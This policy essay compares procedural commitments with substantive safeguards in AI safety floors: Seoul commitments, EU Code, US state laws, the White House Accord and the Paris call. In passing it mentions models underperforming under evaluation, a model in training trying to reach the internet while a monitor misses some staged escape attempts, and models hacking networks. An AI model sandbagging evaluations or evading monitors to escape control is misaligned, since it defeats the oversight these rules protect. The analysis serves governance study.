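# Procedural commitments and substantive safeguards in common safety floors for AI developers

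## What a common safety floor is and what it can require

A common safety floor is a minimum level of caution that all or most frontier developers accept, whether by pledge, by a shared code of practice or by law. Each developer may go further. Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that compete to train the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the group small.

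Such a developer may come to suspect that its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It can test the model for longer, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. Each option has drawbacks, some of which come from competition. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, as Bengio and colleagues note. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all of them took care, but each still sees a reason to press on. Felstead points to a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause large training runs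 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, in his view because none could be confident that the others would follow.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks from November 2026, and moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer. If OpenAI and Google carry on as before, Anthropic gets its model and its revenue late and also falls six weeks behind them, so some customers may leave for a newer product. If a common safety floor required every frontier developer to wait the same six weeks, Anthropic's model and revenue would still be late, but the delay would not put it behind its competitors.

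The *cost of caution* is everything a developer gives up by being careful, whether in delay, money, product features or disclosed secrets. The *penalty of caution* is the part of that cost that arises only because rivals do not bear it too. In the example, the six weeks of late revenue are a cost whatever rivals do, but the loss of customers is a penalty because it would not happen if rivals also waited. A common floor can remove the penalty, but the rest of the cost remains and every developer bears it.

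A common floor removes the competitive penalty only to the extent that it covers the rivals who matter and they comply with it. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one developer would merely change who leads, and said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A rival outside the floor maintains the penalty for everyone inside it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American developers and policymakers who fear this about China. The same rule can also burden some developers more than others. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out proposals for federal law in November 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks objected that large developers could absorb the fixed costs but the makers of small custom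 models could not.

### The range of requirements

Much of what developers have agreed to so far depends on *safety frameworks*, the policies developers publish on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Nine contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

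A floor can require developers to have such a document or to follow it, or it can set some of the content for all developers. A *procedural commitment* is a duty to carry out or disclose an activity (publishing, evaluating, auditing or reporting). A developer can meet it whatever the results. A *substantive safeguard* is a required level of protection, stated so that a developer can fail to meet it even after following every procedure. A *halt condition* specifies a finding or measurement that requires a developer to stop training, internal use or release until the developer meets a stated requirement.

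To tell procedural commitments from substantive safeguards, it helps to ask whether a developer could comply fully with a proposed floor and still release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The table applies this test to seven kinds of requirement, ordered roughly by how demanding they are. Every row uses the same imaginary model, which gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon.

| The floor requires the developer to | For this model, that means | Could it comply and still release the model with weak safeguards? |
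|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish its safety framework and its test results | Yes. It publishes an alarming result and releases |
| Carry out a process | Test for biological risk before release | Yes. Nothing follows from the result |
| Follow its own written policy | Do what its framework says about biological risk | Yes, if the framework asks for little |
| Pass an outside check | Obtain a favourable finding from an auditor or evaluator | It depends on what the checker measures against |
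| Meet a general standard | Keep the risk "reasonable" or "acceptable" | Not if someone else applies the standard; easily if the developer does |
| Meet a specified safeguard level | Show that its defences stop a stated share of expert attempts to get weapons help | No, unless the level is itself too low |
| Stop on a stated condition | Hold the model back until its defences pass that trial | No, unless the developer controls the condition |

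A good deal of actual law falls in the third row. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses. Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. One has promised in its framework never to release such a model without strong filters, and the other has promised only to review the matter. If both release without filters, only the developer with the stricter framework has broken its commitment, and so only that developer has broken the law on this point.

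General standards are harder to classify as procedural or substantive, because the answer depends on who applies them. A court that hears a case after a disaster can find that a developer followed every procedure and still behaved unreasonably, which makes the standard substantive. Before release, usually nobody is in a position to make that judgment. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's own decision to accept a risk. In an earlier update to the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also noted that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk. A *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, can also be procedural or substantive. A duty to write one is procedural, but a duty to persuade a sceptical regulator with it is substantive,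 because the developer can fail to do so.

Safety frameworks that set risk thresholds can differ in what they require when a model reaches them. Under the 2025 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, Meta does not release a model it rates "high" risk and stops developing one it rates "critical". NVIDIA, the chipmaker, scores its models from one to five, and the top score requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, which can be NVIDIA's own ethics committee. That committee may decide to stop development, but the score alone does not require it.

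### Three hard cases

The first case, a duty to evaluate with no duty to act on the result, fails the test outright. A developer can run its trials, learn that the model can help a novice, record this and release it anyway. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters a great deal, because a model can perform worse under evaluation than it would elsewhere. But if the results have no consequences, a developer can still satisfy the duty just by conducting the evaluation, however thorough it is.

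The duty can still be useful. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 so that the evidence they produced could later show lawmakers which risks needed precise rules. Customers, insurers and journalists may also react to a bad result, but the floor does not require them to, and they may not. One added sentence would turn the duty into a halt condition: if the trials show this ability, the developer may not release the model until these defences pass.

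A promise to halt at a threshold that the developer sets for itself looks like the opposite case. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Such a promise can have real content as one company's pledge, because once the developer has said publicly which ability will make it stop, others can catch it if it continues after reaching that threshold.

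A developer's promise to halt at a threshold it sets itself is substantive for that developer, as long as it leaves the promise unchanged, but procedural as a common floor. A rule that every developer must make such a promise requires each to have a threshold, but not to put it at any particular level. A developer could set the threshold far above any model it expects to build, or could judge its own test results and find that the model falls just short. It could also revise its framework, since all twelve frameworks provide for updates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI narrows the choice a little. According to the passage METR quotes, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Taken by itself, that clause still lets a developer whose model reaches the top tier add another above it. To make the halt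 substantive for everyone, somebody other than the developer has to set the threshold or decide when a model has crossed it.

Audits cause the most confusion, probably because the word suggests a verdict on safety. Bengio and colleagues use it for two kinds of review, one of a model's performance and effects and one of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures. For example, an auditor might check whether a company follows its own rule that a senior manager must read the test report and sign before any release. The auditor pulls the files on twenty releases and finds that each has a signature dated after the report. The audit is clean because the control works as the company intended, but it doesn't assess whether the manager should have signed.

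The same holds when the control is technical. If a company intends its filter to stop half of all requests for weapons help, and an auditor confirms that it does, outsiders have learned something useful about a weak safeguard. Such an audit makes the company's claims more believable, but it fails the compliance test because it does not set a level for them. It would pass if the auditor measured the company against a level set by someone else. Anyone who reads that a floor includes "independent audits" therefore needs to know what the auditor compares the company with and what happens after a bad report. Amodei's November proposals, as UA.News describes them, do attach a consequence, since a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

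### Binding force and precision

Whether a safety commitment is procedural or substantive is independent of whether it is voluntary or legally binding. Amodei classes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. These laws are binding but mainly procedural. He now asks for substantive rules modelled on aviation, under which qualified third parties would test every model above a certain size and the government could block those that present unacceptable risks.

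A voluntary arrangement can also be substantive. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme. Developers have their models evaluated for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers are told and pause related work. The capability is then analysed and precautions are put in place. Work resumes only once the model meets certain safety thresholds. In the first of the four versions the paper discusses, the scheme is backed only by public pressure, with no contract or statute, but it still specifies when work must stop and what is required to restart it.

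Whether developers would honour such a pledge is a fair but separate concern. Legal force affects how likely a developer is to comply, while the test is about what the world gets if it does. Legal form also has other consequences. Felstead compares versions of a pause in which developers take the same action but face different risks under American antitrust law. A developer that stops voluntarily runs little risk, rivals that sign a formal agreement to stop may be illegally restricting output, and a statute requiring them all to stop would largely remove the problem.

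A commitment can be substantive without being precise. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. The wording is vague, but an outside judge with the power to apply it could find that OpenAI had fallen short. Precise terms can also leave out substance. xAI's framework refers to quantitative thresholds and metrics, but only as ones the company "may utilize". Amodei's November proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. This rule is definite and would delay a developer, but the developer could wait the full period and then use the model with the same safeguards it had at the start. Precise wording makes a breach easier to see, but a developer can breach a rule by providing too little protection only if the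 rule requires a level of protection.

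## What existing common floors oblige developers to do

Seven instruments now place shared obligations on rival AI developers. The first was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025 the European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security. Three American states then passed laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, finalized through amendments in 2026, and Illinois' SB 315. The two newest are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, and the Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026.

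Most of these instruments' requirements are procedural. The Seoul commitments and the EU Code both contain a promise to stop, but the developer is the first to judge whether the condition for stopping is met. None of the seven instruments specifies, for example, what share of weapons requests a developer's filters must block.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | State laws | White House Accord | Paris call |
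|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer publish? | A safety framework | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where managing the risk requires it | A safety framework (California, New York); safety procedures and tests (Illinois) | Nothing under the four layers | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; evaluation results that are not sensitive |
| What must it do? | Assess severe risks, set thresholds, plan for reaching them | Assess and reduce four named risks, secure the model, report incidents | Follow its own framework (California, New York); report serious incidents (all three) | Run controls, have insiders and an outsider check them, report to a board committee | Allow independent evaluation, set up a way to interrupt models, strengthen internal oversight |
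| Who sets the capability threshold? | The developer | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can object | The developer (California, New York) | There is none | There is none; signatories are to build a common evaluation framework |
| Is a safeguard level fixed? | No | In part, for protection against theft | No | No | No |
| Must it halt, and on what finding? | Yes, if it cannot keep risk below its own threshold | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable; the European Commission can also demand a recall | Only if its own framework promises this (California, New York) | No | No stated finding |
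| Who checks? | Nobody | The AI Office, and outside evaluators in most cases | State authorities | An outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Independent experts test models; nobody checks compliance |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the law behind the Code | Up to $1 million per violation (California); up to $1 million, then $3 million (New York) | Reputation | Reputation |
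| Who is covered? | Sixteen companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI | Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue (California, New York) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten companies, six governments, four civil-society bodies |

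Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four voluntary texts. Google has signed all but the Paris call. Meta signed the Seoul and White House texts but declined the EU Code, and xAI accepted only the Code's safety chapter.

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list of Paris signatories released by the Canadian prime minister's office. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the civil-society signatories are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an early endorser, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. The confusion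 may come from the meeting where the leaders launched the call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Japan attended, along with Britain, Sierra Leone and the American Treasury secretary, none of whom are listed as signatories.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join the declaration. Any extra testing it led Anthropic and OpenAI to do would therefore still put them at a disadvantage to less cautious competitors.

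The California and New York laws apply whether or not a developer has signed anything. Their main duties cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### Promises to stop at a line the developer draws

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments each agreed to define a threshold at which a severe risk from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company must explain how it chose the threshold and track how close its models come to it. It may develop or release a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no precaution can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

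On its own, that last clause is as strong as anything in the seven instruments, since it can require a company to halt development as well as release. But the company sets the threshold, measures its own model against it, and decides whether its precautions have brought the risk back down.

Two companies could each develop a model like the one in the earlier comparison, which gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. One has set its threshold at meaningful help with any known biological weapon, and the other at the ability to design a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If neither can find a filter that works, only the first has promised to stop, although their models are equally dangerous. The second could release its model without breaking the Seoul commitments.

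The commitments give outsiders some say in how companies set their thresholds. Companies should define them with input from trusted parties, including home governments "as appropriate", and should give concrete examples of situations they would consider intolerable. A government could use these provisions to press a company whose threshold looked far too high. But it could not require a different threshold, and the company could reasonably reply that it had taken the advice into account.

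The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, which would have been a natural occasion to compare their thresholds. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary from a British defence and security institute, the organisers left follow-up by these companies out of the programme. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* also criticises the summit for ignoring the Seoul promises on risk thresholds and capability evaluations. Companies did publish frameworks, and METR compared twelve of them, but no official body assessed whether the thresholds were low enough.

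The EU Code starts from a similar promise and adds more of the content itself. It applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that the EU's AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A signatory must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
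- harmful manipulation of people.

A developer that would rather not look for signs of, say, loss of control cannot leave that risk out of its framework.

The signatory writes its own acceptance criteria for each risk. These are normally the measurable tiers described earlier, and the signatory must justify them and leave a safety margin. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing it.

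The Code's wording would therefore still let a signatory approve its own dangerous model by writing generous criteria. Unlike the Seoul commitments, though, the Code requires each signatory to send the framework containing those criteria, along with a report on each model, to the AI Office. This is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code also expects independent evaluators to test the model. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and when the developer has searched properly but found no qualified evaluator.

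The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Signing the Code is one way to show that they do so. Meta, which did not sign, has to show it by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that breaks its duties under the Act, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

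These powers bring the European floor closer to a substantive one than the wording of the Code suggests. If a developer concludes that a weak filter makes the biological risk acceptable, the AI Office can disagree, and the developer cannot settle the matter by showing that it followed its own criteria. Neither the Code nor the Act gives a figure for how much protection is enough, so the developer cannot know in advance what the AI Office would accept, and how demanding the floor is will depend largely on the officials who apply it.

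### A minimum for security

Of the Code's rules, those on the theft of model weights come closest to setting a specific level of safeguards. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Signatories must therefore define a *security goal*, stating which attackers their defences should withstand.

The developer writes its own security goal, as it does its risk tiers, but the Code requires the goal to cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect, given its models' current and future capabilities. A goal of stopping only amateur hackers would not qualify, nor would one that ignored the risk of the developer's own engineers stealing the model weights.

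An appendix then lists protective measures, such as tight control over who can access the weights, screening of staff who have that access, and outside security reviews. A developer can substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. A developer with complete paperwork can therefore still fail this part of the Code if its weights are too easy to steal. The hardest question is whether the developer must be able to withstand a major state's intelligence service. The Code names no such adversary, so the developer must decide whether to expect one, and the AI Office must decide whether to accept its answer.

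The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Guarding the weaker model would achieve little, but the exemption means that one developer's decision to release its weights can lower what the Code requires of others.

### Laws against breaking one's own rules

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of a model. The law penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

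The statute defines the harm these thresholds are about. A catastrophic risk is one in which a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Because deaths cannot be measured before they happen, the developer has to rely on test results, and the law leaves the developer to decide which result shows that a model is getting close to posing this risk.

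This design has an advantage over a bare pledge because a developer risks a penalty if it publishes a strict policy only for show. If a company promises not to release a model without a certain safeguard and then releases it without one, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks.

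The same design rewards a developer for promising less, since a stricter framework is easier to break. A framework that requires senior staff only to "consider" the test results, for example, is hard to violate.

SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, a developer might find on 1 March that its new model has crossed a threshold, raise the threshold that day, release the model on 2 March and publish the revised framework on 30 March. The statute appears to allow this. The change might become public sooner, because the developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Regulators and journalists could then use this evidence to question why the developer raised the threshold, but the law does not give the state power to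 hold the model back.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows the Californian design closely. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state is setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee them. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, whereas California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei puts Illinois' SB 315 in the same class of transparency laws.

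Even New York's higher penalty is small compared with the largest European fine. A developer with €20 billion in turnover would need to commit some 200 repeat violations in New York before its penalties matched that fine. Deterrence also depends on how likely the state is to discover a breach, so incident reports and whistleblowers may matter more than the size of the penalty.

### Four layers of controls in the White House Accord

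Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed it. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four "layers" of controls and audits.

In the first layer, a company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as it intends. This monitoring takes place during training and after release, and covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal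 team and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever a model in training tries to reach the open internet. The engineers who run the monitor are the first layer. The second layer is a separate team, which stages escape attempts and finds that the monitor misses one in three. The third is an outside firm that repeats the test. Three months later, the board committee asks whether anyone has fixed the monitor. A company that did all this would know much more about its own safety than one that relied on its engineers' word.

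A developer could still choose how good the monitor had to be, because the second and third layers check only whether the controls are "operating as intended".

One phrase in the first layer goes further, saying that the controls are there to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company could run every control and pass every audit, and its model could still break into a hospital's network. If the phrase describes a result that the company must achieve, it is a substantive safeguard and the company has failed to meet it. But the company has complied just by having the controls if the phrase only describes their purpose. The wording allows either reading, and nobody has the job of deciding which one applies.

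Accounts of the Accord also differ on how firmly it commits the companies. Republic World writes that it "mandates" the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* is softer, saying that the framework "asks" companies to act and that they are "expected" to do so. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, presents the layers as steps companies should take.

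The document's wording explains some of this. It opens with a statement of opinion, "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company cannot breach a belief, and a "should" is closer to advice than to a promise. A firmer sentence appears near the end, in the longer extract printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories again say they "believe" the controls and audits are critical, but add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise to carry them out. The distinction could matter if a customer or regulator later accused a company of misleading the public, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise than that it never held a belief.

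No penalty follows in either case. The Accord is voluntary and officially described only as "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

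### Who counts as an independent auditor

Because no regulator backs the Accord, it depends heavily on its third layer. Critics object that the Accord does not say who counts as an independent auditor. Business Standard notes that it also creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing.

The clause on the third layer calls for the company to "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator but does not define "independent". The word could mean only that the auditor is not an employee. It could also rule out a firm that earns most of its income from the company, or one that helped design the controls it is checking. A stricter version would let someone other than the company choose the auditor, or would protect the auditor from dismissal after a bad report.

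Suppose a company pays a consultancy to build its system for detecting misuse, then hires the same consultancy the following year to assess that system. The company could call the consultancy independent because it is a separate business, but the consultancy would be assessing its own work for a client it hopes to keep. Another company might hire a demanding research group that has no other dealings with it. Both companies could claim to have implemented the third layer, and an outsider would have trouble telling which claim deserved more trust.

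The lack of a common test method adds to this, because two honest auditors can reach different verdicts on the same safeguard if one spends a day trying standard tricks and the other gives specialists a month. A customer therefore cannot compare a clean report on one company's models with a clean report on another's.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The report goes to the board committee, whose independence the Accord also doesn't define, so a careless audit and the problem it missed could both stay private. A defender of the Accord might answer that auditors have reputations to protect, and that a field this new needs room to try different methods before settling on one. Both points have some force, but reputation works best when outsiders can see the work.

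### The Paris call and the duty to interrupt a model

BetaKit reports that the companies behind the Paris call have committed to "shutting down their systems when things go awry". If so, the call would contain a halt condition that companies from several countries jointly accepted.

Other accounts of the same text describe a smaller commitment. According to ABC Color, which draws on the French presidency's communiqué, developers commit to setting up mechanisms for interrupting their models' operation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) also refers to interruption mechanisms. The two accounts are similar and more specific than BetaKit's paraphrase, so they are probably more reliable.

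The two readings differ greatly in what they require. A developer that must have a mechanism for interrupting its model needs, in effect, a working off switch. It has to know where copies of the model are running, who may stop them and how fast. This is useful and takes some work, particularly for a model that acts on its own on many computers at once. A developer that must shut its model down also needs to know which event obliges it to use the switch. None of the three accounts names such an event. Under the commitment as ABC Color describes it, a signatory with a working switch would have complied even if its model broke into another company's network and the signatory left it running.

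The call's other commitments for developers are to inform the public about the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks and undertake to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

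The most distinctive part is shared evaluation. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to set up a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. ABC Color adds that they will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. Global News expects this to help people compare models, which is difficult while each company describes dangers in its own way. In existing frameworks, one company's "high" risk and another's "critical" may refer to the same ability or to different ones. A common format would at least put the underlying results side by side.

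A common evaluation framework could later support a common threshold, but it does not set one. Signatories might agree on exactly how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, yet each could still decide what score is too high.

The call is not binding, and Libnanews found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

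## The argument that process-only floors are easy to agree on because they cost little

Since 2024 rival developers have accepted many procedural duties but almost no fixed levels of protection. One explanation is that procedures cost them little. If so, a floor that every developer is happy to sign may be popular because it will change very little. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers readily accept a duty that asks for little more than they would do anyway.
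2. Publishing a framework, running evaluations and reporting to a board are things that leading developers mostly do already, or could do without holding back a product for long.
3. Developers would therefore sign a process-only floor, and comply with it, even if it made none of them more careful.
4. A floor reduces the penalty of caution only if it makes less careful developers spend time or money that they would otherwise have saved.
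5. A process-only floor therefore leaves most of the penalty in place.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made the general argument about why parties choose easy terms and then keep to them, but they were writing about treaties between states. The claim that procedures place little burden on AI developers needs separate evidence, and there is some in the history of the American state laws.

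### Depth and the choice of easy terms

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties, even though few treaties carry any punishment, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues compare them to a school board member checking whether cuts to the music budget did any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and at fifteen concerts in a district that made no cuts. The totals are about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

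Few governments will spend years negotiating terms they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they picked terms close to what they would have done anyway. This is a selection problem, because the treaties that exist are not a representative sample of the treaties states could have signed.

Downs and colleagues compare the difficulty of treaties by their *depth*, the extent to which an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the parties would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend before then. They admit that both estimates are crude.

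A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework can have some depth even for a developer that already publishes one. If the developer had planned to stop publishing the following year, the law would prevent that. The first estimate would still put the law's depth near zero, because it considers only what the developer was doing when the law passed.

Deep agreements are harder to keep, and Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why. Without a treaty, two states each charge a 100 per cent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariff while the other cuts. Only the threat that the other will return to high tariffs for a while stops a state from cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. In their example, the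 threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but developers face the same pressure. Secretly releasing early gains little for a developer that has promised to wait a week, but one that has promised to wait six months could gain most of a product generation. Its rivals would therefore want to know what happens if it cheats.

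The historical evidence mostly fits this argument. The 1972 interim arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, but let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, cut the number of launchers and bombers while allowing the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. An anti-pollution plan for the Mediterranean won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. When governments did agree to steadily deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also strengthened the penalties. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation against a state that breaks the rules goes ahead unless every member objects.

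The treaties that ended the Cold War are hard to reconcile with this account. One eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, yet neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that such deep agreements exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that it may have wanted the cuts anyway. They may be right, but if any deep treaty without penalties can be explained away like this, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their account.

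They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If developers became much more afraid of their own models, for example, a demanding floor might become easy to agree on. Easy agreement is therefore a reason to check a floor's depth, but it doesn't prove the floor is shallow.

### The correlation between depth and enforcement

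The most striking part of the case is often a later figure, a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement. Downs (1998) reports it in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. It comes from *Designing Multilaterals*, a paper that he and two colleagues presented at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in August 1997.

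The researchers examined the fifty environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and had been signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, with phrases such as "appropriate action". The other ten provided for fines, enforcement under domestic law, a specific sanction, or a procedure for imposing one. The researchers scored each agreement separately for enforcement and depth, and found that deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement.

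For the depth score, they compared the situation when states signed each agreement with later published accounts of its effects. Downs calls this measure "admittedly crude". One problem here is that it measures how much behaviour changed after signing, not how much the treaty required. If two treaties required the same cut in pollution but only one had fines, and the fines made its members comply, that treaty would score as deeper. The correlation could therefore arise because penalties work, even if governments had not chosen easy terms for the treaties without them.

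Either reading suggests that a floor with no penalty, such as the White House Accord, probably isn't making its signatories do much that they strongly want to avoid. The correlation does not separate procedural duties from substantive ones, so it cannot show that procedures are inherently shallow. A burdensome procedure backed by a large fine could be deeper than a requirement for weak safeguards.

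### Ambiguity and lack of capacity

The main opposing view predates this argument. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argues that states that fall short of a treaty very often do so without having calculated that cheating would benefit them. As Downs summarises this position, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of capacity to comply, and the time that social and economic change takes. The remedies are to clarify the rules, make everyone's conduct more visible, and provide money and expertise, because punishment doesn't give a government the trained inspectors it lacks.

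Some evidence supports this. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) describes research that compared nine countries' performance under five environmental accords and found that administrative capacity was crucial, including trained staff, money, legal authority and access to information.

The same could be true of AI developers. A small company might skip a test for biological risk because it has no biologists, and two honest companies could disagree about whether a safeguard has "sufficiently" reduced a risk. If problems like these are the main obstacle, a process-only floor is worth more than the five-step argument implies, because it makes companies hire specialists, build tests and agree on common terms, which they would need before they could meet a demanding safeguard level.

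But this view mainly explains why parties break agreements, while the selection argument is about which agreements they make. Both could be right, since developers could choose undemanding terms and then breach them only by accident. In a note to their article, Chayes and Chayes themselves report that members of the international whaling convention fully observed the catch quotas its commission set, and that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

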